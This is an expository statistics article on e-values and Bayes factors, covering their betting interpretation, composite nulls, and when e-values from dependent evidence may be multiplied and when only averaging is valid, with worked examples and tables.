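# Combining e-values and Bayes factors when the evidence may be dependent

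## What is an e-value, and when is a Bayes factor one?

An e-value is a number that measures how strongly data count against a hypothesis. It is never negative, and if the hypothesis is true, it averages at most 1 over all the data that could have turned up. A large e-value is therefore unlikely when the hypothesis is true, so it is a reason to doubt the hypothesis. A Bayes factor, which is closely related, is the number by which Bayes' rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses when new evidence arrives. Many, but not all, Bayes factors are e-values.

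The condition on the average determines how several pieces of evidence may be combined. A reviewer with five trials of one drug has to combine the evidence into one number, as does someone with several reasons to raise the odds they give to a catastrophe from AI. They can multiply e-values from independent sources, and they can average e-values even when they don't know how the sources depend on each other.

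### Odds, likelihood ratios and Bayes factors

Statisticians weigh evidence against a null hypothesis, or null, and call its rival the alternative. Formally, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions over the possible data. It is simple if it contains one distribution, as "this coin is fair" does, and composite if it contains more than one. "This coin does not favour heads" is composite because it covers every chance of heads from zero to one half.

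When both hypotheses are simple, the evidence in the data *x* is the likelihood ratio q(*x*)/p(*x*), the probability of the data under the alternative divided by their probability under the null. Suppose the null is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75. Each head multiplies the ratio by 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 and each tail by 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, use an example of eight tosses with seven heads and one tail. The likelihood ratio for these tosses is 1.5⁷ × 0.5, or about 8.5.

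A composite hypothesis has no single probability for the data, so a Bayesian supplies one. She spreads a prior, a set of weights that sum to 1, over the distributions in the hypothesis and takes the weighted average of the probabilities they give to the data. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor. For two simple hypotheses it is just the likelihood ratio. Either way, Bayes' rule gives

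$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{Bayes factor}.$$

Suppose a reader thought beforehand that the coin had a 10% chance of being the biased one and a 90% chance of being fair. The eight tosses multiply her prior odds of 1 to 9 by 8.5, which gives posterior odds of about 0.95 to 1, or a probability of 49%. Another reader who started at 1% could use the same factor and would end near 8%, because the Bayes factor depends on the priors within each hypothesis and not on the prior odds between them.

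The base-2 logarithm converts factors to bits. A factor of 2 is one bit and a factor of 8 is three, so the eight tosses give about 3.1 bits of evidence against the fair coin.

### The definition, and the bet behind it

An e-variable for a null hypothesis is a nonnegative function *E* of the data that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E] \le 1 \quad \text{for every distribution } P \text{ in the null.}$$

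The e-value is the function's value on the observed data. The likelihood ratio for one toss of the coin passes the test because, if the coin is fair, the ratio is 1.5 half the time and 0.5 half the time, so its average is 1.

The condition is usually explained as a bet. Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen (2019), in *Safe Testing*, imagine a ticket that costs one dollar and pays *E* dollars after the data are observed. If the null is true, nobody can expect to gain by buying such tickets, since the bet is fair when the average of *E* is exactly 1 and unfavourable when it is below 1. Ramdas and Wang describe the same bet as a game between Forecaster, who vouches for the null, and Skeptic, who doubts it. Before the outcome, Skeptic writes down what he wants to receive in each case, and Forecaster accepts only terms that would not lose him money on average if the null is true. The e-value is the amount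 Skeptic's dollar has become, so if he holds 8.5 dollars after eight tosses, he has some grounds for doubting the null. If the null is composite, Skeptic plays a separate game against each distribution in it, all on the same data. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, identify the e-value with the smallest of his winnings, or a smaller amount.

Skeptic must fix his bet before seeing the data. Suppose he could instead pick the best-fitting alternative after one toss: a two-headed coin if it landed heads, a two-tailed coin if it landed tails. The likelihood ratio against a fair coin would be 2 either way, so he would double his money even if the coin were fair. This is the generalized likelihood ratio of classical statistics for a single toss. It is not an e-value, because its average under a fair coin is 2, and an e-value's average under the null can be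 at most 1.

How surprising is a large e-value, then? Markov's inequality answers in one line. Take an e-value of 20 and let **1**{*E* ≥ 20} be the indicator that equals 1 when *E* reaches 20 and 0 otherwise. The indicator never exceeds *E*/20, so for every *P* in the null

$$P(E \ge 20) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\mathbf{1}\{E \ge 20\}\big] \le \mathbb{E}_P\big[E/20\big] \le \tfrac{1}{20}.$$

The same rule applies to any other threshold. If the null is true, an e-value of 100 or more has probability at most 1/100. A test that rejects the null when the e-value is 20 or more will reject a true null at most 5% of the time, the customary limit in much of science.

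The bound is exact for a bet that pays 20 dollars with probability 1/20 and otherwise nothing, but it is loose for most others. With eight tosses, the coin's e-value exceeds 20 only if all eight land heads, which has probability 1/256 for a fair coin. A p-value is the probability, under the null, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, so small p-values count against the null. The reciprocal of an e-value always works as a p-value, and Vovk and Wang (2020) prove in *E-values* that no other conversion valid for all e-values improves on it. But because the bound is loose, the reciprocal is usually a poor p-value. Ramdas and Wang compare the two on a test statistic that is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the null. The ordinary two-sided p-value falls to 0.01 at about 2.58 standard deviations from zero, while the reciprocal of their e-value falls to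 0.01 at about 3.27.

In return, the likelihood ratio can be used as an e-value by someone who doesn't know when the experimenter planned to stop. The record of eight tosses, for example, ends in five heads in a row. If she had planned eight tosses from the start, the p-value is 0.035. If she had planned to stop at the first run of five heads, the same data give a p-value of 0.078. The likelihood ratio is 8.5 and is an e-value under both plans.

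### Every Bayes factor against a simple null is an e-value

Let the null be a single distribution with probabilities p(*x*), and let m(*x*) be the probability of the data under the alternative, averaged over whatever prior the analyst has put there. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_P[\text{Bayes factor}] = \sum_{x:\,p(x)>0} p(x)\,\frac{m(x)}{p(x)} = \sum_{x:\,p(x)>0} m(x) \le 1.$$

The p(*x*) cancels, leaving a sum of probabilities. This sum equals 1 unless the alternative gives some probability to data that the null rules out, in which case it is less than 1. The analyst can use any prior on the alternative, provided they fix it before seeing the data. A poorly chosen prior still gives a valid e-value, but one that is seldom large when the null is false.

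Conversely, e-values against a simple null are very nearly the same as likelihood ratios. If *E* averages exactly 1 under the null, then the products *E*(*x*)p(*x*) are nonnegative and sum to 1, so they form a probability distribution, and *E* is the likelihood ratio of this distribution to the null. An e-variable with a smaller average lies below some likelihood ratio.

### Composite nulls

With a composite null, the cancellation fails. For example, the null might allow two coins, which land heads with probability 0.2 and 0.6, while the alternative is a coin that lands heads with probability 0.8. A Bayesian who gives the two null coins equal weight calculates the probability of heads under the null as 0.4. Her Bayes factor for a single toss is 0.8/0.4 = 2 for heads and 0.2/0.6 = 1/3 for tails.

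If the coin is the 0.6 coin, the null is true, but the factor averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1/3, or about 1.33. Skeptic can therefore expect to make about 33 cents per dollar by betting against a true hypothesis. With the 0.2 coin, the average is about 0.67. The definition of a Bayes factor guarantees only that these averages come to 1 when weighted by the prior, so the average for a particular coin can exceed 1.

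A Bayes factor's average under a distribution in the null can exceed 1, but if the prior gives that distribution weight *w*, the average is at most 1/*w*. The denominator of the Bayes factor is at least *w* times the probability that this distribution assigns to the data. The Bayes factor is therefore at most 1/*w* times a likelihood ratio against the distribution, and that likelihood ratio has an average of at most 1. With equal weights on two coins, the average cannot exceed 2. For a distribution with a weight of 1/100, the bound is 100, which is too loose to be much use.

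Whether this is a defect depends on how much one trusts the prior. An average of 1 is enough for someone who believes that the null distribution was drawn from her prior. Ramdas and Wang object that a scientist's prior may convince nobody but her, which seems fair when the prior inside the null is little more than a guess.

Some Bayes factors avoid this problem. The Bayesian t-test asks whether the mean of normally distributed data is zero when their spread is unknown, so its null contains one distribution for each possible spread. The usual version puts the same prior on the spread under both hypotheses, with density proportional to one over the spread. Although this prior does not integrate to 1, Chugg and colleagues note that the resulting Bayes factor is still an e-value for each possible spread.

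### The repair in *Safe Testing*

Grünwald and colleagues keep the Bayesian treatment of the alternative and change the prior on the null. The analyst picks any prior she likes on the alternative and computes the averaged distribution, call it *Q*. She then searches all possible priors on the null for the one whose averaged distribution, call it *P\**, lies closest to *Q*. Closeness here means the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average under *Q* of the logarithm of q/p\*. The name for *P\** is the reverse information projection of *Q*. If a closest prior exists, the Bayes factor q/p\* is an e-variable for the whole composite null. (The theorem also covers cases where no prior attains the minimum.)

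The reason is short enough to give. Shift a sliver of prior weight from *P\** towards some distribution *P* in the null. For a small shift, the divergence from *Q* changes at the rate

$$1 - \mathbb{E}_P\big[q/p^*\big].$$

If the Bayes factor averaged more than 1 under *P*, this rate would be negative and the shift would bring the null closer to *Q*. But *P\** is already the closest choice to *Q*, so the average is at most 1 under every *P* in the null.

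In the example, the mixture of the 0.2 and 0.6 coins nearest to a 0.8 coin is the 0.6 coin alone, so the repaired prior puts all its weight on that coin. A cruder repair, universal inference, divides by the highest probability that any distribution in the null gives to the observed data.

| Denominator | Value for heads | Value for tails | Average, 0.6 coin | Average, 0.2 coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
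| Equal weights on both coins | 2.00 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| Closest prior (all weight on 0.6) | 1.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Best-fitting null coin for each outcome | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.47 |

Both repairs bring the averages down to 1 or below, and both lower the evidence from a head from 2 to 1.33. On tails, universal inference gives a smaller value than the repair that uses the closest null. Ramdas and Wang show that, for a fixed alternative, the e-value built from the closest null is never smaller than the one from universal inference.

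Some Bayesians dislike the closest prior because it depends on the prior on the alternative, so the analyst can no longer choose the two separately. In the coin example, it also gives the 0.2 coin zero probability, though nobody believed that coin was impossible. *A discussion of the paper "Safe testing" (2024)*, written for a meeting of the Royal Statistical Society, remarks on such "highly unusual" priors. It adds that when e-values arrive in sequence, only the first can be interpreted as a coherent Bayes factor. Grünwald and colleagues grant that the construction may feel "un-Bayesian" but consider this a minor drawback for a factor that frequentists can accept as well. They also point out that when the null is a special case of the alternative, Bayesians already agree that the two priors should match in some way. The matched prior is hard to defend as an expression of belief, but it does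 make the Bayes factor an e-value.

### Which way the evidence points

The factors so far all have the alternative in the numerator, so a large value counts against the null. If the null and the alternative are both simple, the reciprocal p/q is an e-value for the alternative, and it is large when the data favour the null. In the coin example, p/q is 2/3 for heads and 2 for tails, and its expected value under the biased coin is 1.

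Under the fair coin, however, the same reciprocal averages (2/3 + 2)/2, or 4/3, which exceeds 1, so it is not an e-value for the null. It is easy to treat it as one by mistake when some items of evidence favour the alternative and others favour the null. An item that favours the null has to enter the calculation as a number below 1, such as 0.5. Inverting it to 2 to match the others changes the hypothesis being tested partway through the calculation.

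A small e-value does not always support the null. The constants 1 and 0.1 are both e-variables, for example, though neither depends on the data. A small e-value may only mean that Skeptic bet timidly or on the wrong thing. Chugg and colleagues count a small e-value as evidence for the null only if its reciprocal is an e-value for the alternative and the alternative is a serious hypothesis about the world.

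Their example of an unserious one is the file compressor zip. In 2005 Ryabko and Monarev found that zip could shorten the output of standard random number generators, which should rarely happen with fair coin flips. The number of bits saved is the base-2 logarithm of an e-value against the null hypothesis that the bits are random. If 1,000 bits shrink to 980, the e-value is 2²⁰, about a million. That is strong evidence against the null, but nobody would conclude that the bits came from the odd probability distribution implicit in zip's code.

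### Where the idea and the name come from

Harold Jeffreys made the Bayes factor a tool for testing in the 1930s. The betting approach has separate origins. Jean Ville studied betting strategies against probability laws in 1939, Abraham Wald built sequential tests on running likelihood ratios in the 1940s, and John Kelly worked out in 1956 how a gambler should stake his money to make it grow fastest. Ramdas and Wang consider Herbert Robbins closest to the modern outlook. Around 1970 he used products of what would now be called e-values to design tests that an experimenter can stop at any time.

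The general concept got a name only after a burst of papers, several of them in 2019. In March of that year, Glenn Shafer argued for reporting evidence as a "betting score". *Safe Testing* followed in June, and Vovk and Wang's paper on combining e-values in December. The groups had been using different words for the same thing, and Vovk, Shafer, Grünwald, Ramdas and Wang settled on "e-value" in a 2020 video call. The *e* stands for both expectation and evidence. They had also considered *s* for "safe", *b* for "bet" and *m* for "martingale".

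Several other statistics are also called e-values. BLAST, the standard program for searching databases of genetic sequences, reports an E-value that is the number of matches of similar quality one would expect by chance, so a smaller value indicates a stronger match. Pereira and Stern used the term in 1999 for a Bayesian measure of support for a hypothesis. In epidemiology, VanderWeele and Ding introduced an E-value in 2017 that measures how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away an observed effect. None of these has to average at most 1 under a null, so the rules for combining e-values do not apply to them.

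## When may e-values and Bayes factors be multiplied, and how badly does it fail otherwise?

An analyst may multiply e-values that come from independent sources, and the product is again an e-value. If *E*₁ and *E*₂ are independent under a distribution *P* in the null, the expectation of their product equals the product of their expectations:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_1E_2] = \mathbb{E}_P[E_1]\,\mathbb{E}_P[E_2] \le 1.$$

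Each further independent e-value multiplies the expected product by at most 1, so the argument covers any number of them. In the betting picture, Skeptic bets one dollar on the first experiment and everything it returns on the next. If the e-values are 10 and 3, he ends with 30 dollars. Measured in bits, the evidence adds, here 3.3 + 1.6 = 4.9. The likelihood ratio for the eight coin tosses was also such a product, with one factor per toss.

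Multiplication lets very weak evidence accumulate. Vovk and Wang simulated 10,000 draws from a normal distribution with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. The e-value of each draw was its likelihood ratio against a normal distribution with mean 0. One draw yields about 0.007 bits of evidence on average, but 10,000 draws yield about 72. They compared the running product with Fisher's 1932 method, the classical way to combine independent p-values. The reciprocal of Fisher's p-value was larger over roughly the first 2,000 draws, and then the product caught up. That comparison favors Fisher's method, since the reciprocal of a p-value is not an e-value. The product exceeded an optimistic upper bound on the e-value that Fisher's p-value could support.

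Vovk and Wang show that no valid rule for combining independent e-values can exceed their product when every input is 1 or more. Suppose a rule turned 4 and 5 into 25 instead of 20. Take one bet that pays 4 with probability 1/4 and otherwise nothing, and an independent bet that pays 5 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Each has expectation 1, so both are e-variables. They pay out together with probability 1/20, and the rule then gives 25, so its expectation is at least 25/20 = 1.25 and it is not valid. The same construction works for any inputs of 1 or more.

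They call this a very weak kind of optimality because it no longer holds once an e-value falls below 1. If the e-values are 10 and 0, the product is 0 and stays 0 whatever later e-values it is multiplied by. The average of 10 and 0, which is also a valid e-value, is 5.

### Evidence that arrives in order

Strict independence is rare in practice. A second laboratory reads the first laboratory's result and then decides how many patients to recruit, which dose to give and how large an effect to bet on. Its e-value depends on the earlier one through all of these decisions. Fortunately the product rule needs less than independence. E-values are sequential if each has expectation at most 1 under the null given all the earlier ones:

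$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_k \mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1}] \le 1 \quad \text{for every } k.$$

Vovk and Wang imagine laboratories 1, 2, 3 and so on reporting in order, each ensuring that its result is a valid e-value given the earlier results. In the drug example, if the drug does nothing, the new patients' outcomes are independent of the earlier results. The second laboratory's e-value therefore averages at most 1, whichever bet the laboratory chose after seeing the first result.

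To see that the product is still valid, let *M*ₖ be the product of the first *k* e-values, with *M*₀ = 1. Once the first *k* − 1 values are known, *M*ₖ₋₁ is a fixed number and comes out of the expectation:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[M_k \mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1}] = M_{k-1}\,\mathbb{E}_P[E_k \mid E_1,\dots,E_{k-1}] \le M_{k-1}.$$

So on average each step leaves the product no larger than before, and since the product starts at 1, its expectation never exceeds 1. Such a sequence is a supermartingale, or a martingale if each step leaves the average unchanged. A gambler's fortune in a game that never favours him is an example.

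A gambler cannot gain an advantage in such a game by choosing when to stop, so the product is a valid e-value even if the analyst monitors it and decides when to stop. Ordinary p-values lack this property, and an analyst who recomputes one after each new observation will eventually reject a true null. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) uses the running product to avoid this "peeking" problem. The one restriction is that each bet may depend only on past observations.

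Vovk and Wang (2022), in *Merging sequential e-values via martingales*, show the benefit of requiring e-values only to be sequential, not independent. In their example, a scientist tests whether a normal mean is 0 when it is really 0.3, with up to 500 observations. Each observation gives a likelihood ratio for some alternative mean against 0. If she fixes the alternatives in advance, the e-values are independent. She can then expect about 32 bits from 500 observations if she happens to fix 0.3 throughout, but only about 18 if she fixes 0.1. If she instead re-estimates the mean before each observation from the earlier ones, the e-values are sequential but not independent. In their simulations, re-estimating the mean did better in large samples than using 0.1 throughout or picking alternatives at random.

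She need not stake everything each time, either. In the same paper Vovk and Wang prove that every valid rule for sequential e-values is matched or beaten by one that updates a fortune *S* as follows:

$$S_k = S_{k-1}\,\big(1 + s_k(e_k - 1)\big),$$

where *s*ₖ is the fraction of the fortune that the analyst stakes on the *k*-th e-value, between 0 and 1, and may depend on the earlier e-values only. Staking everything each time gives the product. Staking half each time on e-values of 10 and 0 gives 5.5 and then 2.75, where the all-in bettor ends with nothing. A bettor may also stop staking once her fortune passes 20. That policy has an odd side effect: a larger early e-value can lower the final figure, because she quits before the good bets come.

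### Bayes factors and the chain rule

Bayes factors obey a multiplication rule that holds under any dependence whatever. The probability of two sets of data *x*₁ and *x*₂ always factors into the probability of *x*₁ times the probability of *x*₂ given *x*₁. This is true under the null, with probabilities *p*, and under the alternative, with averaged probabilities *m*. Dividing one by the other gives

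$$\frac{m(x_1,x_2)}{p(x_1,x_2)} = \frac{m(x_1)}{p(x_1)} \times \frac{m(x_2\mid x_1)}{p(x_2\mid x_1)}.$$

An analyst can always multiply Bayes factors if she computes each one given the evidence she has already counted. The common error is to compute each factor as if there were no other evidence and then multiply.

When the null is simple, the chain rule and the martingale argument express the same fact. The denominator of the conditional Bayes factor, *p*(*x*₂ | *x*₁), cancels out of the factor's null expectation given *x*₁, as it did for a single Bayes factor. Properly conditioned Bayes factors are therefore sequential e-values. When the null is composite, they may not be, for the same reason that a single Bayes factor may not be an e-value.

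Ly, Etz and colleagues (2018), in *Replication Bayes factors from evidence updating*, apply the chain rule to replications in psychology. Their first case is a pair of experiments on whether great apes anticipate that someone will act on a false belief. In each experiment, an ape looked first either at the target, where the person falsely believed an object to be, or at another place. The null is that apes look at random. The alternative puts a uniform prior on the proportion of apes that look first at the target.

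In the first experiment, 20 of 30 apes looked at the target, which gives a Bayes factor of 1.153, practically no evidence. In the second, 17 of 22 did. If an analyst uses the uniform prior again for the second experiment, its Bayes factor is about 6.9, and the product of the two factors is about 8.0. Ly and colleagues instead use the posterior from the first experiment as the prior for the second, and get a factor of 16.448. Multiplying this by 1.153 gives about 18.96, which agrees with the Bayes factor for all 52 observations analysed together.

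The analyst who starts afresh with a uniform prior loses more than half of the evidence because that prior is too spread out. After the first experiment, someone who believes in the effect expects about two thirds of the apes to look at the target, but the uniform prior still puts half its weight on proportions below one half.

Conditioning can also work against the alternative. In a golf experiment with 28 players, those told that their ball was lucky holed 65% of their putts, against 48% for the others, and the Bayes factor was 1.820. A much larger replication found a difference of only 2 percentage points, and the Bayes factor for the pooled data was 0.318. By the chain rule, the replication contributed 0.318/1.820, or about 0.17, which is nearly 6 to 1 against an effect of the kind the original study had suggested. Ly and colleagues recommend computing the conditional factor by this division,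 which requires only a program for ordinary Bayes factors and avoids carrying a complicated posterior from one study to the next.

### Two studies of one unknown effect

A small normal model gives the exact gap between multiplying and pooling. Two studies each produce one observation, which is the true mean plus noise with variance 1. Under the null, the mean is 0. Under the alternative, the mean is drawn once from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and both studies measure that same mean.

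Taken alone, an observation *x* has variance 2 under the alternative and 1 under the null, which gives the Bayes factor

$$B(x) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,e^{x^2/4}.$$

For *n* observations with sum *S*, the pooled Bayes factor is

$$B(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\,e^{S^2/(2(n+1))}.$$

Suppose the first study finds 2. The second study finds either 2 or −2.

| Observations | Separate factors | Their product | Second factor, given the first | Pooled factor |
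|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 1.92 and 1.92 | 3.69 | 4.32 | 8.31 |
| 2 and −2 | 1.92 and 1.92 | 3.69 | 0.30 | 0.58 |

The separate factors depend on *x* only through its square, so they don't reflect whether the studies agree. When the studies agree, multiplying understates the evidence for a common effect by more than a factor of 2. When they contradict each other, the product is 3.69 in favour of an effect, even though the data slightly favour the null. Under the alternative, a first observation of 2 leads us to expect the next to be around 1, so an observation of −2 counts against the alternative.

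The error can even reverse the conclusion of a long series of studies. Suppose ten studies each observe exactly 1. Each study's Bayes factor is 0.91, which slightly favours the null, and the product of the ten is 0.38, but the Bayes factor from the pooled data is 28 in favour of an effect. A single observation of 1 is unremarkable when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, but the mean of ten such observations is 1 with a standard error of about 0.32.

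The product 3.69 is, however, the correct Bayes factor for an alternative in which each study's effect is drawn independently. Under that alternative, a drug that helps in one hospital may well harm in another, and the pair 2 and −2 is no more surprising than 2 and 2. An analyst who multiplies separate factors in effect adopts this alternative, usually without meaning to.

### Why only dependence under the null affects validity

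The product of 3.69 is a valid e-value even though the studies share an unknown effect. Under the null that effect is 0 and the noise in the two studies is independent, so the two observations are independent. The expectation that defines an e-value is taken only over distributions in the null, so it doesn't matter that the observations have correlation 1/2 under the alternative. Both 3.69 and 8.31 are therefore valid e-values against the null. They come from different bets, and because the studies share an effect, one bet is better than the other at detecting it.

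In the ape experiments, whether the proof of the product rule applies depends on the null. Of the 30 apes in the second experiment, 29 had already taken part in the first. Under the null that every look is a fair coin toss, the overlap is harmless, because an ape's two looks are still independent. Suppose instead that the null allows each ape a lasting tendency to look towards or away from the target, and that these tendencies balance out across the species. Each ape contributes one look per experiment, so each experiment on its own would still resemble coin tossing, and each factor would still be an e-value. But the two counts would be positively correlated, and the proof would no longer apply.

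For two e-values the condition can be written down in full. The expectation of a product is always

$$\mathbb{E}_P[E_1E_2] = \mathbb{E}_P[E_1]\,\mathbb{E}_P[E_2] + \mathrm{Cov}_P(E_1,E_2),$$

where the covariance is positive if the e-values tend to be large together. If both average exactly 1, their product is valid when the covariance under the null is zero or negative, and invalid when it is positive. Two e-values may therefore be dependent and still have a valid product, as long as neither tends to be high when the other is high.

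E-values and Bayes factors that reuse data usually cannot be validly multiplied. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps distant galaxies and has published its observations in successive releases, some of which hint that dark energy changes over time. Later releases contain the exposures of earlier ones, so a lucky fluctuation in the early exposures raises the evidence in every release. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) therefore averages the e-values of the releases, and warns that the resulting guarantee is not conditional on earlier releases.

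It also rules out using exp(Δχ²/2) as an e-value, where Δχ² is the number physicists often report for how much better a richer model fits. This is the generalized likelihood ratio, which failed as an e-value even for a single coin toss. Here it fails far worse, because its expectation under the null is infinite. With one extra parameter, Δχ² behaves under the null like the square of a standard normal variable *Z*. In the expectation of exp(*Z*²/2), the exponential growth exactly cancels the decay of the normal density, leaving a constant to integrate over the whole line. A product of such numbers is therefore not an e-value even when the data sets are independent.

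### How badly the product fails

Multiplying e-values fails most plainly when they are copies of a single result. Suppose an e-value is 10 with probability 1/10 under the null and otherwise 0, and five reports repeat it, as five newspaper articles might repeat one study. The product of the five is then 100,000 with probability 1/10, whereas Markov's inequality limits that probability to 1/100,000 for a genuine e-value. The product's expectation under the null is 10,000, when it should be at most 1. When the e-value is 10, the product overstates the evidence as 16.6 bits instead of 3.3. The chain rule gives the correct total of 10. Given the first report, the other four are certain under both hypotheses, so each contributes a conditional factor of 1.

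Dividing the product by a fixed safety margin does not solve the problem, because no fixed margin is large enough. If the 10 is replaced by a larger number *M*, which the e-value takes with probability 1/*M*, the product of five copies has null expectation *M*⁴. This exceeds any margin chosen in advance once *M* is large enough. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) proves likewise that no finite constant makes a product of p-values valid under every form of dependence. Identical copies again cause the failure, because the product of *K* copies of one p-value is its *K*-th power, which shrinks far too fast.

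Exact copies are an extreme case, and a modest correlation is more typical. Consider the e-values

$$E_k = e^{sZ_k - s^2/2}, \qquad k = 1,\dots,K,$$

where each *Z*ₖ is a standard normal variable under the null. *E*ₖ is the likelihood ratio for one observation *Z*ₖ when the alternative shifts its mean from 0 to *s*, and its logarithm is normal, so statisticians call *E*ₖ log-normal. Let every pair of the *Z*ₖ have the same correlation *r* under the null. With *r* = 0.3, for instance, 30% of the variance of each reading might come from a fault in an instrument that all the studies share.

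The null expectation of the product follows from one fact: if *W* is normal with mean 0 and variance *v*, the expectation of e^*W* is e^(*v*/2). The sum of the *Z*ₖ has variance *K* + *K*(*K* − 1)*r*, where *K* comes from the individual variances and the rest from the correlated pairs. Hence

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{k=1}^{K} E_k\Big] = e^{-Ks^2/2}\; e^{s^2\left(K + K(K-1)r\right)/2} = e^{\,s^2 r K(K-1)/2}.$$

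The terms in *K* alone cancel, leaving only the contribution of the pairs. If *r* = 0, the expectation is 1, as it should be for independent e-values. If *r* is positive, the exponent grows in proportion to the number of pairs, so doubling the number of e-values roughly quadruples it. For *s* = 1, the null expectation of the product is as follows:

| Correlation *r* | 2 e-values | 5 e-values | 10 e-values |
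|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 1.35 | 20 | 730,000 |
| 1 (copies) | 2.7 | 22,000 | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ |

An expectation of 730,000 does not mean that the product is usually large when the null is true. Its median for ten e-values is e⁻⁵, less than 0.01, and rare enormous values account for almost all of the expectation. The practical damage therefore depends on how large a claim the analyst makes. With ten e-values and *r* = 0.3, the product reaches 20 about 9% of the time under a true null. Markov's inequality allows 5%, so that is bad but not absurd. It reaches 1,000 about 2.5% of the time, 25 times the permitted rate, and a million about once in a thousand times, a thousand times the permitted rate. With five e-values at the same correlation, the product reaches 20 just under 5% of the time and happens to stay within the limit at that threshold. The failure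 is worst exactly where the claims are most impressive. (In this particular model the correct joint factor is the product raised to the power 1/3.7, which would cut a million to about 42.)

Long sequences make the problem worse. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Pooling Sequential Evidence Across Hypotheses*, study several data streams that an experimenter monitors in parallel, such as ten groups of patients with different diseases. Each round adds one observation to every stream, and each stream has its own running likelihood ratio, which is a valid e-value. They multiply these e-values across groups because the groups share no patients, and they caution that shared patients or a common drift would require a different construction.

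Their appendix works out what happens if the streams are correlated within a round, though successive rounds remain independent. Let ρ be the null expectation of the product of one round's likelihood ratios. After *t* rounds the null expectation of the whole product is ρ^*t*, so any ρ above 1 means exponential growth. For normal observations with an alternative mean of μ,

$$\rho = \exp\Big(\mu^2 \sum_{i<j} r_{ij}\Big),$$

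where the sum runs over all pairs of streams and *r*ᵢⱼ is the correlation of a pair under the null. This is the log-normal formula again, with *s*² replaced by μ² for a single round. Take two streams with μ = 0.5 and correlation 0.3. Then ρ is 1.078, an excess of under 8% that one could easily dismiss. After 100 rounds the null expectation is about 1,800. Five streams with the same pairwise correlation reach that figure in ten rounds.

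Dubey and Huo also show that giving the product a fixed weight, however small, does not solve the problem. In the two-stream example, a mixture with 1% of its weight on the product and 99% on a valid average still has a null expectation of about 19 after 100 rounds. In their setting, a fixed mixture of products is valid at all times if and only if ρ is at most 1 for every product with positive weight. Independence gives ρ = 1. Some dependent streams also satisfy the condition, and certain kinds of negative dependence push ρ below 1. But ρ is never below 1 when the streams are normal with zero or positive null correlations and each likelihood ratio rises with its observation. Shared instruments and shared patients usually produce positive correlations.

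Dubey and Huo prove that an analyst who suspects a common cause does not, in general, get a valid e-value by computing likelihood ratios separately for each state of the cause, multiplying them within each state, and averaging the products over the states. Multiplying within a state is justified because the pieces of evidence are independent given the cause, but the average can be invalid even for a single piece of evidence.

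Suppose a burglar alarm rings on 10% of calm nights and 90% of stormy nights when there is no burglar. When there is one, it rings on 20% of calm nights and 90% of stormy nights. Half of all nights are stormy, and the analyst doesn't know the weather. A ring has a likelihood ratio of 2 on a calm night and 1 on a stormy one, so she averages them to 1.5. For silence, the ratios are 0.89 and 1, which she averages to 0.94. Without a burglar, the alarm rings on half of all nights, so her averaged ratio has a mean of about 1.22.

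The valid procedure averages the probabilities first and then divides. A ring has probability 0.55 with a burglar and 0.5 without, a ratio of 1.1, and silence gives 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. These ratios average 1 when there is no burglar. The same procedure works with many pieces of evidence, but the denominator becomes the joint probability of everything observed under the null, which no longer splits into one factor per piece. The analyst therefore has to know how the pieces depend on each other when the null is true, and someone combining other people's reported factors usually doesn't know this.

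## Why is averaging always valid, and is any other rule better?

An analyst who knows nothing about how several e-values depend on one another can still average them. She gives each e-value *E*ₖ a weight *w*ₖ before she sees the data. No weight is negative, and the weights sum to 1. Then for every distribution *P* in the null,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\Big[\sum_k w_kE_k\Big] = \sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_P[E_k] \le \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

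The first equality follows from linearity of expectation, which says that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, even when the terms are dependent. Products do not generally have this property, so the covariance mattered when the analyst multiplied.

In the betting picture, averaging e-values corresponds to Skeptic dividing his dollar among several tickets before any pays out. If the null is true, no ticket offers him an expected gain, so no division of the dollar does, even if all the tickets pay out on the same event. To earn the product, he would have to put the winnings from one ticket into the next at its original price. If both tickets depend on the same event, a seller who had seen the first pay out would no longer offer that price. The five copied reports of an e-value of 10 average to 10, which is the correct total.

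Vovk and Wang give the example of several teams that analyse the same public dataset and each report an e-value. Nobody could specify how the teams' results depend on one another, but a weighted average of the e-values is still a valid summary.

### What would count as a better rule

Averaging is cautious, since two e-values of 10 average to only 10. To find out whether another rule could do better, Vovk and Wang define a merging rule as a function *F* that turns *K* nonnegative numbers into one and never decreases when an input increases. The rule is valid if *F*(*E*₁, …, *E*ₖ) is an e-variable whenever the inputs are e-variables for the same null, for every null and every form of dependence.

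One rule dominates another if its output is at least as large for every set of inputs, and strictly dominates it if its output is also larger for at least one set. A valid rule is admissible if no valid rule strictly dominates it. Vovk and Wang prove that for every valid rule there is an admissible one that dominates it, so an analyst loses nothing by considering only admissible rules.

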